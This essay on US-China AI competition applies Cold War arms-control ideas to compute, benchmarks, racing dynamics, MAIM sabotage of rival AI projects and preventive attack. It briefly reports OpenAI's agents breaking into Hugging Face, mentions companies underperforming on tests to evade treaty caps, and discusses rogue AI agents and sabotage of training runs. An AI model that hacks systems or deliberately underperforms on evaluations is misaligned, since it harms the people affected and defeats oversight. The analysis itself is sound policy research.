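Countries can deal with vulnerability without launching on warning, as the Soviet silos and mobile missiles show. They can also protect their command systems. In an essay on crises between the two superpowers, Hermann reports that specialists generally agree stability would improve if both countries trusted their forces and command systems to ride out an attack. The American defence budgets for 1985 to 1989 included a major effort to improve command and communications, the benefit of which would not have appeared in a count of warheads or silos.

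### "They have a rifle, we have a rifle"

Some people thought arguing about measures was a waste of time once both countries could retaliate. *Negotiating Primacy* describes a heated Politburo debate in May 1987 in which Mikhail Gorbachev made this case. For him, strategic parity meant a reliable guarantee that the Soviet Union could defend itself. He argued that an enemy would not attack because the retaliation would be unacceptable. If the leadership started counting, "they have a rifle, we have a rifle", he said, it could forget about building socialism.

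Gorbachev still used the word parity, but he no longer defined it by counting weapons. He cared more about economic reform than about small advantages in particular types of weapon, and he wanted to avoid another round of the arms race. This helps explain why he gave up so much in the START talks. *Negotiating Primacy* quotes Michael Krepon's remark that Gorbachev paid for agreements "in a currency he didn't believe in".

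According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can Soviets Accept 'Sufficient' Forces?*, the Nixon administration had earlier adopted a similar standard, "sufficiency", partly because it did not want a promise of numerical parity to limit its options in negotiations. Under this standard, the United States needed neither superiority nor strict equality, as long as its forces could deter Soviet aggression and political bullying.

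A recent model supports part of this view without assuming that the nuclear balance doesn't matter militarily. *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (Debs 2026) allows for a country to escape the stalemate by building a better force. Even then, greater nuclear capability clearly improves the country's security only under narrow conditions.

Gorbachev's argument takes for granted that an attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. That depends on how many weapons survive, whether the order to fire reaches them and whether they get past any defences, all of which a vulnerability measure tries to assess. Two countries can have equal numbers of warheads while only one can be sure of retaliating, so Gorbachev's objection applies much more strongly to counting warheads than to measuring vulnerability.

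If the 300 or so Soviet ICBMs that could have survived a first strike in 1979 carried the 1983 average of 3.6 warheads each, Canavan's rule gives retaliation against 66 percent of American targets. For the 650 in the high American estimate, it gives 90 percent. It is hard to imagine an American president who would accept the loss of two-thirds of the country's most valuable targets but not 90 percent, so at that level Gorbachev had a good case for not worrying about the exact number.

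With only 50 surviving missiles, the figure would fall to 16 percent, and a missile defence might reduce it further. One Soviet memoirist believed that an American first strike could destroy almost the entire Soviet strategic arsenal. Anyone who thought this was true, or soon would be, could not dismiss the threat by saying that retaliation was assured.

Gorbachev's bargaining followed this distinction fairly closely for a while. He gave up half the SS-18s at Reykjavik, but until 1989 he held out for limits on missile defences, which could have intercepted Soviet missiles that survived an attack.

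## The case for measuring AI parity

Gorbachev could dismiss small differences between arsenals because the United States and the Soviet Union could both already retaliate. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point beyond which being ahead stops mattering, which is one reason to measure the gap between two rivals. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a unit, but the obvious candidates are computing power, scores on capability tests, the time lag between their best models, and how widely each country uses its models.

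### Four things to count

Computing power is the closest equivalent to a launcher, because developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run advanced models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more. These figures cover only a few companies, so they don't give a ratio between the two countries.

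The quality of the chips matters as well as the number. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip the United States lets China buy. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent was defending American chip restrictions, so his remark is weaker evidence than a count of chips would be.

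Epoch AI measures capability by combining the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reports a similar lag for one leading Chinese model.

| Comparison | Source | Lag |
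|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind the US frontier, 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| China's DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier, tested April 2026 | CAISI (2026) | About 8 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed models, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average, or 8 index points |

The four months in the last row is the lag for open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, not the lag for China. American companies release some open-weight models too, and Chinese companies can keep their best models closed. Quoting four months as China's lag would understate it, because the other two estimates are almost twice as long.

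Deployment is the hardest of the four to count, because people can run a downloaded model without telling its developer, and governments have good reason to keep military uses secret. Even a known case can be hard to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them in its defence, so it used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). This use would be credited to China in a count by developer, but to Hugging Face's home country in a count by user.

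### Why a gap might be dangerous

A government that can see it is ahead in AI may be tempted to use its lead before the lead disappears, and a rival that can see it is behind may expect this and act early. Equality would weaken both motives. It would also be easier to defend at home, as it was in the 1970s, because neither leader would have to justify a smaller number.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes what the follower might have to fear. A country that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to prevent launch on warning, find the submarines and mobile missiles, destroy the silos, and intercept whatever survived. Its leaders would also have to be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks all of this is physically possible and that cost has been the obstacle. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military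 hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build for the country that leads in AI, while its rival's costs stay the same.

The leader could then afford radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, laser satellites to look below the surface, and underwater drones to follow what they found. Submarines matter most for the United States, which relies on them for most of its ability to retaliate. The leader could also put tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack.

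His argument depends on the price of offence relative to defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses, because its rival can always add missiles more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender wins.

That example needs a hundredfold saving, though. The tenfold saving he predicts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, so the defender would only break even.

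Even a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their spending goes on office work. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent, and sales and administration 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent was the direct cost of what they sold. If AI made research, development, sales and administration free but didn't change direct costs, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, direct costs would also have to fall by at least two-thirds at one company and four-fifths at the other.

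Some of those direct costs could fall, because they include engineers' time and components that are expensive mainly to design and test. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Large savings are therefore possible, but the accounts don't establish that costs could fall tenfold.

Other researchers doubt that a disarming strike would become feasible at all. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents several views on the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not give anyone a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. He reasons that the attacker could not test its plan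 in realistic conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its computers from outside networks.

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might take preventive action even if Fearon was right that the rival could not do it. Pimpale likewise expects governments to expand their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning before anyone finishes building the new systems.

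This is a good reason to watch the gap but a weaker reason to insist on equality. Large fleets of satellites and interceptors would take years to build, and a follower with enough factories could start cutting its own costs only seven or eight months after the leader. The danger Pimpale describes would require a lead that lasts much longer or gives the leader much more in the same time. Faster AI progress could make a lead more valuable even if it lasted no longer. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lag is equivalent to about 8 points. If progress became three times as fast, the same lag would be equivalent to about 24 points.

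Equality may also be less acceptable now than it was to Ford and Brezhnev. Pimpale accepts that the leader has no incentive to join a treaty that benefits only the follower. Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. China would have little reason to accept a fixed second place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

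### How the count depends on its rule

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same test on the same day. The test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in working memory.

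The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies, while the higher score is closer to what OpenAI's customers could get out of the model. SALT II classified missiles by what their type had done in tests, and a similar rule for AI would use a model's highest score under any set-up. But although companies now compete for high scores, a treaty ceiling would give them a reason to underperform.

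Tests can also be too easy to compare the most capable models. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If one country's best model could do a week's work and another's could do a month's, both would be above that limit, and their governments might wrongly conclude that they had reached parity.

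Even within its range, an index is less precise than a count of silos. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with a 90 percent interval from 142.6 to 147.3. At a rate of 14 points a year, that interval covers about four months of progress, equal to the smallest lag in Epoch's comparison of the two countries.

Turning scores into months adds another choice, because companies release models in jumps. Suppose an American model scores 140 in January and the next one scores 146 in July. The following January, a Chinese company releases a model that scores 144. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a newsletter article, describes three ways to measure a gap like this one:

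| Rule | Lag |
|---|---|
| Compare with the American model just below it | 12 months |
| Compare with the American model just above it | 6 months |
| Compare with a line drawn through the American scores | 8 months |

The article prefers the third rule, which seems right, since the first overstates the lag and the second understates it. But a government that wanted more money for its AI programme could choose 12 months, and one that wanted to ease export controls could choose six.

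The figures for open-weight models have a similar problem. Epoch AI puts their average lag at four months and 8 points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the gap looks smaller in months than in points. The leading closed models may have improved faster than the trend in 2026, or the two averages may measure slightly different things.

CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, so it would miss a lead that a company kept to itself. Chips are physical objects, but it isn't always clear which country they should count toward. A Chinese company can rent chips in a data centre in a third country, and those chips would count as China's under a rule based on use but not under one based on location. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on this kind of access, which suggests American officials care about who uses a chip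 as well as where it is.

### What a cap on chips would reward

No treaty limits AI chips, so the effects of such a limit can only be inferred from other cases. SALT's limits on launchers gave each side a reason to put more warheads on each missile, and a limit on chips would similarly give a government a reason to get more capability from each chip. It could build more powerful chips, improve its training methods, or use distillation, which means training its models on the output of a rival's better ones.

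Suppose a treaty allows two countries a million chips each. One country's chips do twice as many calculations per second, and its training methods need only a third as many calculations to reach the same result. That country would have six times the other's effective capacity. Negotiators could limit total calculations per second instead, which would remove the hardware advantage but leave the threefold advantage in methods. Glenn Kent's standard weapon station similarly did not account for better engineering.

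American export controls provide some evidence, though they restrict only one side. DW (2026) reports that Chinese companies, cut off from the best chips, concentrated on open models built on "good enough" technology. It also reports that China's lag behind the United States has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months. That fits the launcher analogy, but it doesn't show that the controls caused the improvement. Chips are expensive, so companies would want to use them efficiently even without the controls.

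A cap could still slow both countries down, but it would become less strict over time. If better methods doubled each year what a chip could achieve, the same number of chips could achieve eight times as much after three years.

It would also become harder to enforce, because a small hidden stock of chips would matter more. Inspectors can count chips but cannot see a better training method by looking at a building. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would need access to both economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that governments and companies make military systems recognisable, for example by using separate hardware. That would make counting military AI more practical, but the count would leave out civilian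 models that their owners could quickly convert to military use.

### When a close race is the danger

The main objection to parity is that evenly matched rivals may take more risks than rivals who are far apart. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explain why in *Racing to the Precipice*, which models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

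Take two teams that both know the leader is ahead by d. The follower can win by cutting its safety to just below s − d, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It is therefore better off overtaking whenever s is greater than d/e. To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety down to d/e, so the probability of disaster is

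1 − d/e, or zero if the lead is at least as large as e.

| Lead (d) | Disaster if e = 1 | Disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

An exact tie is the worst case, however hostile the teams are. Publishing the gap can also raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams with e at 1 have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the average chance rises to about 67 percent. This complicates the case for measuring the AI balance regularly and publicly.

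The percentages depend on the model's assumptions. The model has one winner, one choice of safety level and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. The teams understand the danger correctly but cannot inspect each other or make agreements. If safety work also makes a product more reliable, or if several companies can succeed, a tie is less dangerous.

Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks competition is already making companies cut corners on safety, and he expects the consequences to get worse as the technology improves. But Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments don't know what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. A public measure of the gap could reduce the danger of governments misjudging each other, but increase the danger described in *Racing to the Precipice*, that developers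 neglect safety.

Some evidence also counts against the simplest version of the model. According to Roytburg, Sam Altman told the Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. A company that expected to lose everything by coming second would find it hard to slow down.

The model also applies less directly to countries than it seems to. Every AI model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from the United States, so an American company's closest rival is usually another American company. The United States could be years ahead of China while OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level. A national lead would make it easier for Washington to slow both companies down, if it chose to. Parity with China would make that choice harder, and this is probably the strongest form of the objection to national parity.

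Pimpale worries about a large gap, while in the racing model the danger comes from a small one. If both are right, the safest gap is somewhere between a tie and a very long lead, but no one has worked out where.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The two governments have started talking about AI, but no public account describes them discussing how to measure the balance. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York in September, and China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI. The United States proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

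After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence." It was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Bessent presented the exchange as a way to manage shared risks, but it could also help measure parity, since two governments would have to agree on how to test a model before they could agree on its score.

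Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump promised "joint guardrails", but gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He told NBC that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report cited in the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

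Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation of how either side would check compliance. The rule covers how countries use AI, so two countries could follow it whether their AI capabilities were equal or years apart.

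The Chinese account of the Xi-Trump meeting included a promise of an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The phrase has a broader meaning here than in the nuclear talks. Chinese scholars quoted in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, connected it with trade and Taiwan.

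Chips would be the easiest of the four measures to count, but so far they have come up mainly as a trade dispute. China wants looser export controls and objected to the rules of 16 November. Trump said after the summit that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", and that he would accept selling it none, although China would then make its own.

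## The case for measuring vulnerability to a first move in AI

A count of chips doesn't show how easily a rival could destroy them, or what their owner could do to the rival with a better model. A government might hack, sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project. Separately, it might use its own lead in AI before the rival catches up, for example to win a war or disable the rival's weapons.

No single number can measure both dangers. A project's exposure to attack depends on where its data centres are, how well they are guarded and how quickly its owner could rebuild them. The danger from a lead depends on the lead's size, what it makes possible and how well the other country's armed forces and power grids would hold up. A step that reduces one danger can increase the other. If the leading country protects its data centres, its project is safer from attack, but the country is also freer to use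 its lead.

| | Leader's project is easy to disable | Leader's project is hard to disable |
|---|---|---|
| Large lead | The follower has a strong reason to attack and the means to do it | The follower has a strong reason but lacks the means, and the leader is freer to use its lead |
| Small lead | The follower has the means but little reason | The follower has little reason and lacks the means |

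Averaging the size of a country's lead with its vulnerability to a first move could give the same score to a country with a large lead and well-protected data centres as to one with a small lead and exposed data centres.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, write that if only one country had AGI, it could build millions of autonomous combat drones and overwhelm its rivals' computer defences. It might therefore attack them before they developed AGI themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this a "digital first-strike" incentive and claims that existing treaties cannot address it.

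*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which fear of disaster does not deter competitors from going first. In simplified form, let V be the value of winning control of AGI, p the chance that the winner actually controls it, and C the expected cost of a catastrophe that hurts everyone. Going first is worth pV − C and going second is worth −C, so going first is better by pV, however large C is. If V is 100 and p is 5 percent, going first is better by 5, whether C is 10 or 10,000.

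That result holds only if the country in second place faces the same catastrophe whatever it does. If it could reduce the danger by slowing down, or by stopping the leader, C would no longer cancel out.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal relies on the follower's ability to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a government would try to disable a rival's AI project if the rival were close to superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might lose control of the AI, or might keep control and dominate everyone else, and either outcome would threaten the government's survival. If every government expected such sabotage, none would risk an open race.

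They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with spying. The second step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with a model or its training data so that it performs poorly. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment programme. The later steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, and they want governments to develop better cyber weapons to avoid needing them.

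All of this requires AI projects to remain easy to damage. Burying a data centre could protect it from missiles, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the chips would be difficult, and expanding the site later would be even harder. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Because even a rumour of such a project might alarm a rival, they recommend that governments agree not to fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty restricted missile defences.

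Hendrycks and his co-authors reverse the Scowcroft Commission's preference for weapons that were hard to destroy. They want AI projects to be easy to destroy, so that neither side will try to build a system the other can't tolerate.

The ABM Treaty supports only part of their argument. It left cities exposed to retaliation, but both countries worked hard to protect the missiles they would retaliate with. A large data centre is like a city in that its owner would hate to lose it, but it may also be the source of the threat, as a missile is. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to disable the other's project.

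Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, is right about the nuclear history. The best defence of MAIM is that losing a training run is much less serious than losing a city, so governments could perhaps tolerate a few attacks. That is plausible for hidden sabotage but much less so for missile strikes.

To limit the damage from attacks, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend placing data centres far from cities, making the steps of escalation clear in advance, and using inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They think it would give governments a reason to agree on inspections that would eventually let them develop more capable AI safely.

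### Would the threat work?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the argument into three claims. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the attacker, but notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia might have more reason to attack because it can't otherwise compete. Each probability is conditional on the claims above it being true.

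| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Automated AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one | Nuclear weapons might still deter a superintelligent attacker |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China could not trust American promises to respect its sovereignty | China would fear escalation, and there is no obvious point at which to act |
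| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% | The public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Work might continue in hardened or dispersed data centres |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent.

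A six-month delay to American projects would erase most of the average American lead of seven months if China's own work continued. But Delaney expects that attacking American projects while racing ahead would probably provoke the United States, so China might have to accept limits on its own work too.

Having no clear point at which to attack is a serious problem, because a country can add chips a few thousand at a time and never give its rival an obvious reason to act. Delaney replies that ambiguity can also deter. NATO countries have not said exactly what a Russian drone must do before they shoot it down, but Russia still has to consider that they might.

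Mazarr is more sceptical. He summarises objections from an earlier commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to prevent the attack. The three writers also feared that the two countries would watch each other so anxiously that they could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

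The objection about hundreds of targets applies mainly to missiles, because a hacker who ruins one important training run doesn't have to reach them all. But large cyberattacks have often disappointed their planners. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) examines why their effects have been mostly tactical. Attackers have had trouble predicting what their operations would do, working within secrecy rules, and finding enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to change all three, though not equally. If he is right, progress in AI may make sabotage more effective just as governments become more worried about each other's projects.

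MAIM also depends on governments knowing how far a rival's AI has advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a government could spy on most AI companies through a hidden flaw in Slack or the iPhone. That might show what a company's researchers are doing, but the researchers themselves may not know how capable their next model will be.

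The strategy also has conflicting aims. Hendrycks and his co-authors want companies to protect their models from terrorists but leave them open enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage. Delaney says someone who favours MAIM might support accepting less than the highest level of cybersecurity. Companies can't easily build a defence that stops criminals and small states but lets a great power through.

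### When would a government attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied the political conditions for a preventive attack. They developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and considered three scenarios. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely if a country was trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than if it was trying to stop another country from getting one.

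A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how variables of this kind can interact. Let q be the probability that a rival's project will lead to a disaster for the government considering an attack, L the loss in that disaster, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and W the cost of the resulting war. An attack looks better than doing nothing if

q × s × L > W.

Suppose the disaster would cost 100 and the war would cost 30:

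| Chance that an attack would work | Government attacks if it thinks disaster is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 38% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 20% | Never |

Better-protected data centres lower s, which raises the threshold. But q and L depend heavily on what leaders believe. When data centres are exposed, a leader attacks if they think the chance of disaster is 50 percent but not if they think it is 20 percent.

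This creates a problem for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how much AI might change the world could make them more likely to attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised this problem in *Import AI 430* (2025), where he summarised the RAND study by saying that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He wrote that most people would still say leaders should know, but he didn't think that fully solved the problem.

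A RAND summary republished as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure on leaders to attack especially strong. That uncertainty could also discourage them from taking a great risk to stop a danger whose size and timing they don't know.

The finding about monopolies matters because most discussions of sabotage assume that the follower attacks. A country that already has AGI might expect to win a war with smaller losses. If it would lose only 10 in the war and an attack had an 80 percent chance of success, the threshold in the example would fall to about 13 percent. So a measure of danger also has to include how exposed the follower's project is.

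*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) also gives reasons both for and against expecting a preventive war. Politicians with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but may lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might accept a similar risk if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. Taiwan's status is disputed, and it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

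The historical examples fit the conclusion that war is unlikely. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States carried out neither attack.

Still, nobody has observed a government with a monopoly on AGI, so estimates of what one would do rest on scenarios and analogies. Even a small chance of war between nuclear powers would be worth a lot of effort to avoid. Sabotage could be common even if war is rare, because governments can attempt it secretly and deny it.

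### Five sites or fifty

For physical attacks, the number of data centres can be treated as roughly equivalent to the number of silos. Suppose two rivals each have a million identical chips, one spread equally over five sites and the other over fifty.

| | Five sites | Fifty sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at each site | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Chips lost to three successful attacks | 600,000 | 60,000 |
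| Share lost | 60% | 6% |
| Successful attacks needed to destroy at least half | 3 | 25 |

The two countries are equal by the usual count, but the same three attacks do ten times as much damage to one as to the other. An attacker would be much more likely to stop the five-site project.

Counting sites can be misleading if they differ in size. If the three largest of the fifty held 45 percent of the chips, three well-chosen attacks would destroy 45 percent of the chips, compared with 6 percent if all fifty sites were the same size.

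Delaney says that computing is currently "very centralized" and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy, but Mazarr refers to hundreds of targets, which suggests that data centres are more dispersed. They may have different targets in mind, since a company might train its newest model at a few very large sites while using many more to run the models it already has. An attacker trying to delay the next model could concentrate on the training sites, while one trying to stop a country from using AI at all would have many more targets.

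CFR's *AI Drones and the War in Iran* reports that Iran gave up on fighting the United States military directly and instead used thousands of cheap drones, including in an attack on an Amazon data centre. The drones apparently had no AI of their own. Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasised that above-ground data centres can't currently be defended from hypersonic missiles, but much simpler weapons can also threaten them.

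This is weak evidence for MAIM, though. The discussion describes the Iranian campaign as a kind of economic war, and its purpose was not to stop a rival from developing superintelligence. The two countries were also already at war, so we can infer little from the attack about whether China or the United States would hit the other's data centres in peacetime.

### Where data centres differ from silos

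Destroying a silo also destroys the warheads inside, but an AI model may survive the loss of a data centre and its chips. A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which its owner can copy. If each of the five sites in the example keeps a copy, three attacks destroy 60 percent of the chips but leave two copies of the model. The country can still run it on its remaining chips, or on ones it rents from an ally. An attack does more lasting harm if it comes before training is finished and also destroys the saved progress.

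Storing copies of the weights at more sites can make a project safer from bombs, but it can also make the weights easier to steal. If spies have an independent 1 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from each site, the overall chance of theft is about 5 percent a year with copies at five sites and nearly 40 percent with copies at fifty.

Dispersal also doesn't help much if the sites depend on one another. Suppose a training run needs every site to be working, and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious disruption in a given month. The chance that a disruption stops the run that month is about 10 percent with five sites and 64 percent with fifty. Engineers can design a run to continue after losing a site, so an assessment of vulnerability has to cover the run's design as well as the sites' locations.

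Cyberattacks weaken the comparison further. If all fifty sites use the same software to control their cooling, one flaw in that software might let an attacker shut down every site. Delaney adds that China could insert malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to use the finished model for military work. He also considers a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage power grids and electronics across a wide area. A few such explosions could affect all the sites at once, however many there were.

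It may also be unclear who attacked, or whether anyone did. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that training runs often turn out unpredictably, which helps hide sabotage. For the same reason, a government might blame a rival for a fault in its own software. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need, because the answer would shape how other countries responded.

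Destroying all of a country's data centres, unlike destroying its silos, may leave it as many nuclear weapons to retaliate with as it had before. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons rely on fairly old technology, their locations are closely guarded, and many are on submarines. An attacker that stopped a rival's AI project could therefore still suffer devastating retaliation.

An exchange ratio is also hard to calculate, because an attacker that destroys chips with malware or drones may not lose any of its own.

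The pressure to act early also takes a different form in AI. A president can launch a missile before an attack destroys it. A government that expects an attack on its data centres might instead hurry to finish training a model, or start using one before anyone has tested it properly.

Analysts would have to look outside the AI project to measure how tempting it would be to use a lead. They would need to estimate how many of the rival's nuclear weapons would survive an AI-assisted attack, whether its leaders could still give orders, and how quickly it could restore its power and communications. Much of this resembles Glenn Kent's comparison of how badly a country would fare if it struck first and if it struck second. But AI could change the chance of finding a submarine or intercepting a missile faster than analysts could update the calculation.

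Even if nuclear forces were secure, a country would still have some reasons to use a lead in AI. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with AGI could fight and win more proxy wars, because its rivals would not risk nuclear war over distant territory. If governments began to doubt their nuclear forces, they might give more people authority to launch, or build systems that fire automatically after an attack. Those changes would make retaliation more certain but increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

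### Resilience instead of sabotage

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways to discourage attacks on AI projects into three groups. A government can protect its project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive. Threats work badly against secret attacks because a government has to know whom to punish.

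Mazarr's alternative to MAIM relies mainly on protection and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities and preparing the rest of society for AI-assisted attacks. The United States would also keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

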